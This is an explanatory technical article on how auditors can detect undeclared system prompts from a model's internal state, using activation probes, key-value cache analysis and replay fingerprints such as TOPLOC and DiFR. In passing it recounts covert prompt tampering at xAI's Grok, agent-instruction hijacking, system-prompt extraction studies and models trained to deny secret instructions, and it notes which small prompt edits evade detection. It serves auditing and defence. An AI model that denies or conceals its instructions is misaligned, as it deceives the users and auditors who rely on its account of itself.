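# Detecting hidden system prompts from a language model's internal state

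## What is a hidden instruction, and what can an auditor see?

A language model produces text by continuing the text it has already received. When a company offers a model as a chatbot, that text normally starts with a system prompt, which the company writes to tell the model how to behave. The prompt may set a persona, describe the tools the model can call, or rule out certain subjects. Most users never see it. Detecting a hidden system prompt means using the numbers a model computes while it replies to work out that the prompt was present and, if possible, what it contained. The person who attempts this, the auditor, cannot read the prompt.

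*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking what a provider actually ran, and one of its test cases shows why such a check is useful. A provider hosts an openly available model for paying customers and silently puts an 84-word system prompt before each conversation. Whenever a user asks about health, energy or an active lifestyle, the model must mention a supplement called "Jack's vitamin mix" and explain how it suits that user. The model must also be honest and avoid sounding too promotional, so the recommendation may well read like ordinary advice. A user who asks about tax returns will probably never see the recommendation.

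At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI made an undisclosed change to the instructions of its chatbot Grok. Users of the social network X who asked Grok about baseball or video games then received remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Nearly two days later, xAI said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had broken company policy (Newsday, 2025). xAI also admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). The company had already blamed an employee in February, when Grok's instructions included censoring criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

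People noticed the May change to Grok because it went wrong. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok that day with a photograph from a dog show, told reporters that whoever made the change had apparently made a mistake that caused the answer to come up far more often than intended. The supplement prompt doesn't have this flaw because it affects answers only when the subject is health.

WhatsApp's help pages provided another example in October 2026. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes text on the pages that browsers did not display. One note was an instruction for an AI not to refer users to a data protection regulator if they could not delete their accounts because they had lost their phones. WhatsApp replied that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot, that a bug had exposed them, and that it did not want the chatbot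 to give legal advice. Saltman has a commercial interest in the story because he runs a data-deletion company, but copies at the Internet Archive preserve the wording. There were 102 hidden blocks on 80 of 545 pages, and most were mundane, according to *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026). Outsiders can also plant instructions. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) reports on software that rewrites an AI agent's trusted instructions so that the agent inserts advertisements.

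A hidden instruction is any instruction or persona that someone gives the model without disclosing it to the auditor, whatever the motive. Such secrecy is common. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited Anthropic and xAI with publishing system prompts and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own website and apps, but not the interface other businesses use to build on its models.

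Even when a provider publishes its system prompts, the model may have received a different one. In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, xAI quoted a sentence from the system prompt it blamed. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this sentence appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. An auditor therefore has to distinguish the declared prompt, which is the full input the provider says the model received, from the input the model actually received.

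### Why not ask the model?

A model's instructions influence what it says about them, so a hidden prompt can make the model deny that the prompt exists. A model without a hidden prompt can also make one up. An auditor therefore can't establish whether a hidden prompt exists from the model's answer alone.

Grok said on a Wednesday that it appeared to have been instructed to address "white genocide", but by the next morning it denied any such programming, as NBC DFW reported in *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). Grok also gave one researcher the supposed text of the change, but in *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Platformer declined to treat that text as evidence because chatbots make things up.

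Persistent questioning often works. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models, with orders to protect it, and an AI agent under human direction extracted it from 296 of them. But the experimenters already knew the code, while an auditor looking for an unknown instruction has nothing to compare the answer with. Training can also teach a model to apply a secret fact or instruction while denying, when asked directly, that it knows it, as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) showed.

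### What the model computes

An auditor can instead examine the model's computation. A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. The system prompt and the user's messages go in as one sequence, with markers indicating who wrote which part. Serpa and colleagues stress that these role labels are a convention the model learns to follow, and that nothing in its architecture separates the parts.

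The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one of the open models in the *TOPLOC* experiments, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an adjustment to a token's vector and adds it to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. The term can also cover other intermediate quantities, but most detectors of hidden instructions use the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it, and repeats the process.

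Information moves between tokens through attention. At each layer, the model derives three further vectors from a token's activation: a query, a key and a value. To update token *t*, it compares the query of *t* with the key of each token *s* up to and including *t*. It turns the results into weights that sum to one:

weight of *s* = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) ÷ (the same expression summed over all permitted tokens)

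Here d is the number of entries in the key. The model then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every token of the reply can draw on the system prompt, but nothing the user types later can change the prompt's activations.

The server stores all the earlier keys and values in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The dimensions that Ong and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 8B imply 65,536 stored numbers per token across all layers, or about 131 kilobytes at the usual two bytes per number. A hidden prompt of 100 tokens would take up about 13 megabytes of cache, far more than its few hundred characters of text.

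The simplest tool for examining activations is a probe, a small classifier trained on them. The auditor runs the model many times with an instruction and many times without it, records the activations, and fits a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers so that the weighted sum is high when the instruction is present and low when it is absent. The probe then gives each new conversation a single score.

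### Three places to put an instruction

The most familiar place for a hidden instruction is the prompt text. This includes the system prompt and any other passage the provider adds to the input, such as a note on a help page that a support chatbot retrieves.

An instruction can also be stored in the cache. Providers often process a long prompt once, save its keys and values, and load them at the start of each conversation. The request to the server then doesn't need to contain the instruction as text, but the model still attends to it. A provider could also optimise the stored vectors directly, and they might then not correspond to any readable sentence.

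Finally, a provider can train the behaviour into the weights, the billions of fixed numbers that define the model. Backdoors, which are trained-in behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present, are one example. Training adds no extra tokens to the conversation, so a method that looks for the influence of undeclared tokens cannot detect the instruction.

### Three questions an auditor might ask

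In detection, an auditor tries to determine whether a model received any instruction beyond its declared system prompt. The presence of a system prompt is not in itself cause for alarm, since nearly every commercial chatbot has one.

In identification, the auditor tries to determine which of several known instructions the model received. If there are ten candidates, guessing is right one time in ten, and a classifier has to beat that. The method's weakness is that the list may omit the actual instruction. A classifier whose only options are the supplement prompt and a prompt about praising tacos will assign a political instruction to one of the two, unless its designer has added a "none of these" option.

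In recovery, the auditor must work out what the instruction says without a list to choose from. Simple accuracy is a poor measure here because many wordings express the same order. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) scored matches in meaning for *PRISM*, a system that turns activations into a list of instructions. They measured the share of true instructions that the list covers and the share of listed instructions that have no basis. An auditor could succeed at detection and fail completely at recovery, so a result on one task is weak evidence about performance on the others.

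### Counting hits and false alarms

Results on detection usually come as two rates. Suppose an auditor tests a detector on 1,000 conversations, of which 200 contain a hidden instruction:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction present | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No hidden instruction | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The true-positive rate is the share of instructed cases that the detector flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Of the 220 alarms, 40 are false, and that share would be higher if fewer than one in five conversations had hidden instructions.

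Both rates depend on the score the auditor requires before raising an alarm. To compare detectors without fixing that threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random instructed conversation scores higher than a random clean one. For example, if three instructed conversations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the instructed conversation scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

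A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many instructed cases when the auditor tolerates few false alarms. For example, if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the instructed cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### What the auditor holds

How hard it is to detect a hidden instruction depends on the auditor's access. An auditor can often read the visible text, meaning the user's messages and the model's replies. Having the weights and a declared prompt to check against also makes a large difference. With both, the auditor can attempt a replay, which means running the same weights on the declared prompt and visible text and comparing the activations.

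Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the service that hosts it chooses the system prompt, as the Future of Life Institute noted about DeepSeek and Meta in an earlier edition of its indicator. A customer of such a service can therefore have an exact copy of the model without knowing which system prompt the service uses.

| What the auditor receives | Does it cover the hidden tokens? | Weights available? | Declared prompt available? |
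|---|---|---|---|
| The whole key-value cache | Yes, directly | Usually | Perhaps; useful but not essential |
| Activations over visible text | No, only their influence on later tokens | Usually | Sometimes; a replay requires it |
| Activation fingerprints | No, only their influence on later tokens | Yes, necessarily | Yes, necessarily |
| Operating statistics | At most as a count or a delay | Not needed | Sometimes, or only its length |

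Access to the whole cache gives the auditor the most to work with, because the cache contains the keys and values of the hidden passage, which the auditor must then interpret. It is also the access a secretive provider is least likely to grant.

An auditor who has activations only for the visible text can see only the hidden passage's effects on later tokens. Gressel and colleagues worked under a strict version of this condition. Their system received activations from the last 128 tokens of a reply and nothing from the prompt, declared or hidden, though it was built on the weights of the model under study.

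An activation fingerprint is a short summary of the model's activations that the provider stores while the model runs. The version by Ong and colleagues takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the corresponding final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B. A summary this small is of little use for reading an instruction. The auditor instead checks it against a replay, which requires both the weights and the declared prompt.

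Operating statistics are measurements of the server's work, such as the number of tokens in the cache, the memory in use, or the time before the first word of a reply. An auditor can use them without access to the weights. They might reveal that extra text was present, but they contain almost no information about its content.

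## What trace does a hidden instruction leave inside the model?

A hidden prompt's effects on the visible tokens after it begin in the first layer, where a short calculation gives their exact size.

### The first layer

Before the first attention step, the model works on each token separately. It looks up the token's vector, rescales it, and multiplies it by fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The word "tired" in a user's message therefore has the same first-layer value whether or not a prompt about vitamins comes before it. *LaCache* (2026) uses this to speed up a related type of language model, computing the first layer's vectors once and reusing them while the token stays the same.

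A hidden prompt shifts the positions of the visible tokens. For example, 100 hidden tokens push every visible token back by 100 places. Many models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *KVBoost* (2026) gives a formula showing that position affects the match score between a query and a key only through the distance between the two tokens. The hidden prompt doesn't change the distances between visible tokens, so their first-layer match scores with one another stay the same. If the cache stores keys after rotation, an auditor who knows the unshifted keys could still work out the size of the shift.

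Attention then mixes in the hidden tokens. They add new terms to the sum that divides each attention weight, and leave the visible tokens' terms as they were. Let *a* be the hidden tokens' share:

a = sum of exp(q · k / √d) over the hidden tokens ÷ the same sum over all permitted tokens

Every visible token's weight shrinks by the factor 1 − a, which gives

new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × average hidden value

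The average weights each hidden token by the attention it receives. He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived this formula in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* for prefix tuning, which adapts a model by training a few vectors placed before the text. The formula therefore also applies to an instruction that a provider stores in the cache as optimised vectors instead of words.

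A small example has two visible tokens, two hidden ones and a = 0.05:

| Token | Value | Weight without the hidden prompt | Weight with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | (−4, 6) | – | 0.03 |
| Second hidden | (1, 3.5) | – | 0.02 |
| First visible | (3, 0) | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Second visible | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.475 |

Without the hidden prompt, the output is (2, 1), halfway between the two visible values. The hidden values average (−2, 5), so the new output is 0.95 × (2, 1) + 0.05 × (−2, 5) = (1.8, 1.2). The change is (−0.2, 0.2), which is *a* times the difference between the hidden average and the old output. A hidden prompt can therefore receive attention and still leave little trace if its values are close to the output from the visible text alone.

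Each layer of a real model runs many of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The share *a* differs across heads and tokens.

### Later layers

The model adds the heads' combined output to the token's residual stream. The layer's feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the result, so they differ too.

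To continue the example, suppose the token's residual stream starts at (1, 1) and the model adds the attention output to it. The stream becomes (3, 2) without the hidden prompt and (2.8, 2.2) with it. If one component of the second-layer key is the first number minus the second, the hidden prompt lowers that component from 1 to 0.6. The cache stores these keys, so from the second layer on, the visible tokens' own cache entries carry a trace of the prompt.

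Later tokens attend to these altered entries, so a token that doesn't attend to the hidden prompt can still pick up the change from an earlier token that did. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on one token's influence on another. Apart from a constant, the bound is the product of the attention weights along each path through the layers, summed over all paths. The formula for *a* still describes each attention step in these layers, but its "old output" is no longer what the model would have computed without the prompt.

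Engineers have measured such changes because they want to save time by storing a document's keys and values once and reusing them in requests where different text comes first. To do this, they need to know how wrong the stored entries will be. In *CacheBlend*, Yao, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested three models and found that about 10–15% of tokens changed much more than the rest, and that these were largely the same tokens from one layer to the next. In *DARIC*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrected the keys for rotation and found that the change was largest at the start of a passage and shrank from there. It also grew with the amount of earlier text they had left out.

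The trace is probably concentrated in a minority of tokens, so averaging over a whole conversation could hide it. But the passages left out in these experiments were long, and a system prompt of a few sentences may well have a smaller effect.

### Through the state or through the text

The supplement prompt can affect activations by two routes. In the route through the state, each new token of the reply can attend to the prompt itself. In the route through the text, later tokens can also attend to the words "Jack's vitamin mix" once they appear in the reply. Those words would have much the same effect in a copy of the model that read the same reply but had never received the prompt.

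A detector may be using only the text. Suppose an auditor trains a probe on replies written with and without the supplement prompt. If most of the instructed replies mention the vitamin mix, the probe can score very well just by detecting that mention. Anyone reading the chat could do the same, and the probe would fail on a conversation where the mix doesn't come up, such as one about tax returns.

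To separate the routes, the auditor can run the model on identical visible text with and without the hidden prompt. Any difference in the activations must then have come through the state. The same is true of any change the hidden prompt makes to the activations over the user's first message, because the model has not yet written anything. Both routes seem to matter. When Gressel and colleagues kept the replies fixed but blocked attention to the prompt, the share of instructions that PRISM recovered fell from 77% to 54%.

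### Changing one word of a persona

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, compared system prompts that differed by one word, such as "You are a good student" and "You are a bad student". They followed each prompt with one of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and the words "The best answer is", then measured the model's probabilities for the next token. The visible text was the same for every persona, so the persona could affect these probabilities only through the model's internal state.

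The hidden instruction seldom changed whether the model answered correctly. Llama 3.2 1B, the main model in the study, got 272 questions right only when told to act as a good student and 245 only when told to act as a bad one, together less than 4% of the total. An auditor reading the answers would have had very little evidence of which instruction the model had been given.

Poonia and Jain used activation patching to find where in the model the persona affected the answer. They took questions that the model got right under one persona and wrong under another, copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed run, and measured how much the correct answer's score recovered. Across ten pairs of personas, the feed-forward blocks in layers 1–3 and the attention in layers 9–11 consistently had large effects. In the first layer, copying the feed-forward output at the persona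 word alone worked nearly as well as copying it at every position.

The early blocks had no direct effect on the answer, so their influence had to pass through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that early layers build a richer representation of the persona at the word itself, and that attention in the middle layers then uses it to shape the answer. Results for Llama 3.2 3B largely agreed with this, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B also showed strong effects in two other places.

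All three models are small, and the patching covered only questions where the persona made a difference. The study shows how an instruction that affects the answer does so, but it doesn't measure the trace left by an instruction that has no effect. Differences between similar personas also had weaker effects. Only 143 of Llama 3.2 1B's answers changed between right and wrong when "sharp" replaced "good", and patching between the two recovered less. A hidden prompt that differs only slightly from the declared one would probably also be hard to notice.

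### A concept that remains in the cache

The persona word was still in the input when the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead removed the source of the influence beforehand, so their experiment tests what the cache entries of visible text can carry by themselves.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. For each of nine concepts, such as love, death or programming, they computed a vector by comparing the model's activations on requests to talk about the concept with those on requests to talk about anything. They added this vector in layers 21–42 while the model processed a fixed first exchange and built its key-value cache. Then they stopped adding it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The wording was the same with and without an injection, so information about the injection could reach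 the model's answer only through the cache.

With no further explanation in the prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how earlier states can reach later tokens.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which concept they had injected. They scored the answers in bits of mutual information, where 0 means the answers are unrelated to the injection and 3.17 means perfect identification. The best of 24 prompt combinations reached 1.66 bits. With that combination, the model's internal probabilities identified programming 99.9% of the time but never identified cats or bread.

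These results partly depend on which layer the researchers examined. They converted the activations of intermediate layers into next-token probabilities, a technique called the logit lens. The signal first appeared at about layer 48, and the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58–62 before dropping sharply in the last two or three layers. An auditor who reads an intermediate layer may find information that the model's answer leaves out.

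Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, and injections did not change the answers to plain factual questions. But answers to questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by as much as 25.8 percentage points, so some of the extra "yes" answers may reflect general uncertainty. The effect of the explanatory document also varied by model, and in Llama 3.3 70B it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

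Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the injected content may persist in the cache without the model recognising it as an injection. An auditor only needs the content to persist. The harder problem is that a hidden sentence may have a much weaker effect than their injection, which altered the first exchange directly in 22 layers.

### What weakens the trace

Models often direct most of their attention to the first token, which is usually a standard marker that opens the input. In a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of attention went to the first token. The marker's value vector tends to be small, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. If the marker receives 80% of the attention and the hidden prompt receives a quarter of the rest, *a* is 0.05.

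Barbero and colleagues tested the effect in Gemma 7B by changing single words, for example "greatest" to "best". The change disturbed the model's other activations much less when the opening marker was present than when they removed it. The special role of the first token also complicates the caching measurements. When a passage is processed alone, its own first token takes on this role, which may explain part of the large change Wang and colleagues saw at the start of passages.

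The trace in new replies weakens as a conversation gets longer. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would receive 20% of it in a 500-token input and 1% in a 10,000-token input. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked one attention head of LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations and found that the system prompt's share of attention instead stayed roughly level within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. They also found that the larger LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less closely over eight rounds, but they suggest the loss of attention only as a hypothesis to explain this.

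*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and also found substantial persona drift in some of them. The trace in the text fades too, since *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that wording typical of a persona became rarer as dialogues went on. But an auditor can still examine the first user message. Later text cannot change the activations of earlier tokens, so the trace there is as strong after fifty turns as after one.

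An instruction that is irrelevant to the conversation weakens both routes. When a user asks the supplement chatbot about a tax return, the queries probably match the keys of the vitamin instruction poorly, which makes *a* small. As Yao and colleagues explain, tokens that attend little to the earlier text change little when that text is missing. The reply is also unlikely to mention vitamins. Some difference remains because the exponential in the attention formula is never exactly zero, but the auditor has to distinguish it from the small numerical differences that can arise between two runs of the same model without a hidden instruction.

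## Can replaying a conversation expose an undeclared prompt?

A hidden prompt is easiest to detect when the auditor can replay the conversation and has activations that the provider recorded during the original conversation. Any prompt the provider secretly added would have influenced the recorded activations but not those from the replay.

The auditor doesn't need examples of hidden prompts or to guess the wording. A replay could expose the supplement prompt even in a conversation about tax returns, as long as the trace it leaves is larger than the ordinary variation between two runs.

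A replay also takes less computing time than the original conversation. The provider had to generate the reply one token at a time, but the auditor already has the full text and can compute every activation in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such a pass processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation does. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a replay takes about 1% of the original computing time, although its timings for a 7-billion-parameter model (33 milliseconds against 1,278) come to 2.6%.

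### Why two honest runs differ

The auditor can't treat every difference as proof that the provider ran something else, because GPUs, the chips that run most models, round their results, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Many providers use a number format called bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Just above 256, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPUs usually add in a finer format, which makes these differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

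Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time, so rounding alone doesn't make two runs differ. The results change when something alters the order of the additions. Karvonen and colleagues list several causes, including the type of GPU, the software version and the number of requests the server is handling. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the matrix units in successive generations of Nvidia GPUs also round differently, in ways that Nvidia does not document.

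These differences can change the text itself. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test of the model-serving software SGLang in which 50 trials produced 18 different outputs. The wording can't vary in a replay, because the auditor supplies the reply that the model already gave, but the activations still differ. In VeriLLM's comparison of 1,024 activation values from an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, only 87 matched exactly.

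Engineers can remove much of this noise. SGLang's deterministic mode produced a single output in every test that LMSYS reported. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix-multiplication routines that always add in the same order, and got bit-identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs. If a provider and an auditor both used fully reproducible software, the auditor could demand an exact match, and even a one-word change to the prompt would probably show. But the provider would have to adopt that software, and Cooper and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover attention. In most cases the auditor must still decide how much difference to tolerate.

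### How TOPLOC makes a fingerprint

TOPLOC compares the largest activation values because rounding affects them least. Rounding affects small values most, since they often arise when two large numbers nearly cancel. Ong and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 queries and compared the 2,048th token's activations from generation with the recomputed ones. They compared each value's exponent, the power of two that sets its rough size. The exponents agreed for 91.5% of all 4,096 values and for 99.5% of the 128 largest.

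Once every 32 new tokens, the provider therefore takes the activation after the last layer and picks out the 128 values of largest magnitude. The fingerprint has to preserve each value and its position in the vector, which would take six bytes per value if they were listed directly. TOPLOC instead treats each value's bits as a whole number and finds a polynomial that gives that number at the value's position. The polynomial's 128 coefficients take two bytes each. The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, called the modulus, so it adds no rounding error. Two more bytes record the modulus.

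For example, suppose a fingerprint covers only two values, 5 at position 3 and 2 at position 7, with a modulus of 11. The polynomial is 10 + 2x. At position 3 it gives 16, which wraps around to 5, and at position 7 it gives 24, which wraps around to 2. The provider didn't record a value at position 4, so the result there (18, which wraps around to 7) has nothing to do with the model's activations.

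To check a fingerprint, the auditor replays the conversation, finds the 128 largest values at the same token, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. An exponent mismatch can mean a value has changed size or the provider's top 128 didn't include that position. Where the exponents match, TOPLOC compares the mantissas, which are the remaining digits. The fingerprint fails if it has more than 38 exponent mismatches, if the mean mantissa difference exceeds 10, or if the median exceeds 8.

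### Testing three hidden prompts

To measure the noise between honest runs, Ong and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each of 400 requests and replayed them on different GPUs. They also varied the software that computes attention. They then tested three hidden prompts: the supplement prompt, a one-sentence instruction to avoid statements or opinions about homelessness or poverty, and the three words "Always praise tacos."

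| Run | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Honest, across GPU set-ups | At most 20 |
| Honest, across attention software | At most 28 |
| Taco prompt | At least 67 |
| Avoidance prompt | At least 74 |
| Supplement prompt | At least 95 |

With the threshold at 38, every honest run passed and every run with a hidden prompt failed. Ong and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at the honest runs, so those runs don't independently test the false alarm rate. But any threshold from 28 to 66 would have given the same result.

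The supplement prompt never produced fewer than 95 mismatches, which is particularly encouraging because the prompt was probably irrelevant to many of the requests. These came from UltraChat, whose subjects range from healthy eating to programming errors. An instruction that doesn't affect the answer can apparently still change the last layer by much more than rounding does.

Ong and colleagues didn't test harmless text of similar length, so a hidden sentence about the weather might have caused just as many mismatches. The experiment shows that replay can detect undeclared text, but not that the mismatches depend on the text being an instruction.

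The fingerprints take little storage space. Ong and colleagues calculate that the full last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 70B for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens would take up 6.7 terabytes. TOPLOC's fingerprints, at about eight bytes per token, would take up about 3.3 gigabytes. Replaying the conversations requires more equipment. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lists 71 gigabytes of GPU memory for checking a 13-billion-parameter model with TOPLOC, far more than an ordinary computer has.

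### Small changes to a prompt

A provider could also declare a prompt and then use a slightly different version. Ong and colleagues warn that TOPLOC has much more difficulty detecting small prompt edits than large ones, because small edits have less effect on the largest activations.

Baser and colleagues tested this with 100 attacks, each repeated with 10 random seeds. TOPLOC's accuracy was close to perfect on taco-style prompts, but it was much less reliable when the attack swapped names or adjectives in the prompt. Their own method improved detection of these swaps by 48%. They blame TOPLOC's fixed thresholds and its use of only the last layer. They are promoting a competing method, but their result agrees with the warning from Ong and colleagues and with Poonia and Jain's finding that replacing "good" with "sharp" in a persona changed few answers.

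This gap is serious because a small edit can have a large effect. Replacing one company's name with another in a declared prompt could redirect every product recommendation, and an auditor who relied on TOPLOC's standard threshold might well miss the change.

### Checking the tokens instead

DiFR ("divergence from reference") comes in two versions. One of them, Token-DiFR, needs only the model's outputs and no stored activations, like methods that monitor token log-probabilities.

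A model gives each possible next token a score. Common serving software then adds a random number to each score, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed that generated the random numbers, the replay can use the same ones. The measure for each token is

divergence = highest total in the replay − total of the token the provider returned

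Suppose a user asks how to feel less tired, and the replay gives "exercise" a total of 4.4, "sleep" 4.3 and "Jack's" −1.6. If the provider returned "exercise", the divergence is 0. If it returned "sleep", the divergence is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returned "Jack's", the divergence is 6. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 10,000 had a divergence above 2.

More than 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs, and most also match when the provider has made a small change, so a single token usually gives the auditor little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues therefore average the divergence over many tokens. Their main test was quantization, in which a provider stores the weights with fewer bits to save money. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of their three models, the score at 300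 tokens fell to 0.977 when they counted only false-positive rates below 1%. That stricter score reached 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of the key-value cache was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

### Comparing random projections

Activation-DiFR does use activations. The provider and the auditor generate the same random matrix from a shared seed and multiply each activation by it. This can reduce several thousand numbers to eight, for example. The auditor then measures the distance between the provider's short vector and the one from the replay:

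distance = ‖P·a − P·â‖

Here *P* is the random matrix, *a* is the provider's activation and *â* is the replayed one. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections roughly preserve distances between vectors, so if the full activations are far apart, the short vectors usually will be too.

This version provides evidence even when both runs would choose the same token. It detected 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999 from two tokens, though detecting 8-bit cache compression on Qwen3-30B-A3B could take 16 to 20 tokens. It needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

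An auditor can't assume that a hidden prompt would take 300 tokens or two tokens to detect. Karvonen and colleagues didn't include hidden prompts in their controlled experiments, and quantization affects the model's computation quite differently. The evidence on prompts is much thinner than the evidence on other changes:

| Method | Tests with prompts | Tests with other changes |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Three added prompts; word swaps by Baser and colleagues | Different models, numerical precision, injected noise |
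| Token-DiFR | An audit of public providers, where prompts were one possible cause | Quantization, wrong seed, wrong temperature, sampling bugs |
| Activation-DiFR | None | Mainly quantization of the weights and cache |
| VeriLLM | None | Quantization, replies cut short, forged replies, verifiers that skip the work |

Activation-DiFR should respond to a hidden prompt, since it measures the same kind of change as TOPLOC. Token-DiFR may have more trouble with a prompt that matters only occasionally. If one conversation in a hundred mentions the vitamin mix, averaging could hide the few large divergences. Karvonen and colleagues had this problem with a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens. When they counted only the most extreme divergences, they could detect the bug reliably from 10,000 tokens. The same approach might work for the supplement prompt, but only if the auditor had collected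 some conversations about health.

### An audit of public providers

Karvonen and colleagues also tried Token-DiFR on five companies that were serving Llama 3.1 8B to the public in November 2025. They sent each company the same 2,000 requests and replayed about 500,000 tokens per company. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the token with the highest score, so the auditor doesn't need the seed.

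Groq's results were close to those of the reference model. Silicon Flow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older system prompt and an earlier chat template, the standard text that marks who wrote each message. They think these differences probably explain much of the divergence, but they didn't separate them from other possible causes.

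This is the closest replay has come to a real discovery of an undeclared prompt. The divergence came from an ordinary difference in configuration. The scores alone didn't reveal this, so the researchers had to inspect the services to find it.

### Who should run the replay?

VeriLLM criticizes TOPLOC for needing a trusted third party to rerun the computation. If the provider pays that party or can influence it, a passing result may mean little. VeriLLM instead has a randomly chosen group of computers replay the work. Each one commits to its results before it learns which values the others will check, and loses a deposit if those values are wrong. A provider that fails the check can appeal to a larger group. The system still depends on most of the computers in the whole network being run honestly.

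The objection matters less when the model's weights are public, because customers with suitable hardware can run the replay themselves. It matters much more for a proprietary model, whose developer may share the weights with only one approved auditor. VeriLLM wouldn't easily solve that problem, since every computer in the group needs at least part of the model. Sharing the conversation with more verifiers also puts users' privacy at risk.

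### What does a mismatch prove?

A mismatch well above the noise shows that the provider's record did not come from the declared computation. This finding is useful because it contradicts a specific claim the provider made. A hidden instruction could cause the mismatch, but so could different weights, lower precision or another template.

Even the date can cause a mismatch. Llama 3.2's template normally inserts a date into the system prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, results differed between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched. The model had received different text even though nobody had hidden anything. The declared prompt therefore has to contain every token the model received, including the template and the date.

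The auditor also needs to decide which differences to accept from an honest provider. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching to another common software package caused about as much divergence as compressing the cache to 8 bits. They left that package out of their main baseline. With a stricter baseline, the auditor catches smaller changes but wrongly accuses more honest providers. Ong and colleagues add that a customer might search for requests that cause unusually large rounding errors, to make an honest provider fail the check.

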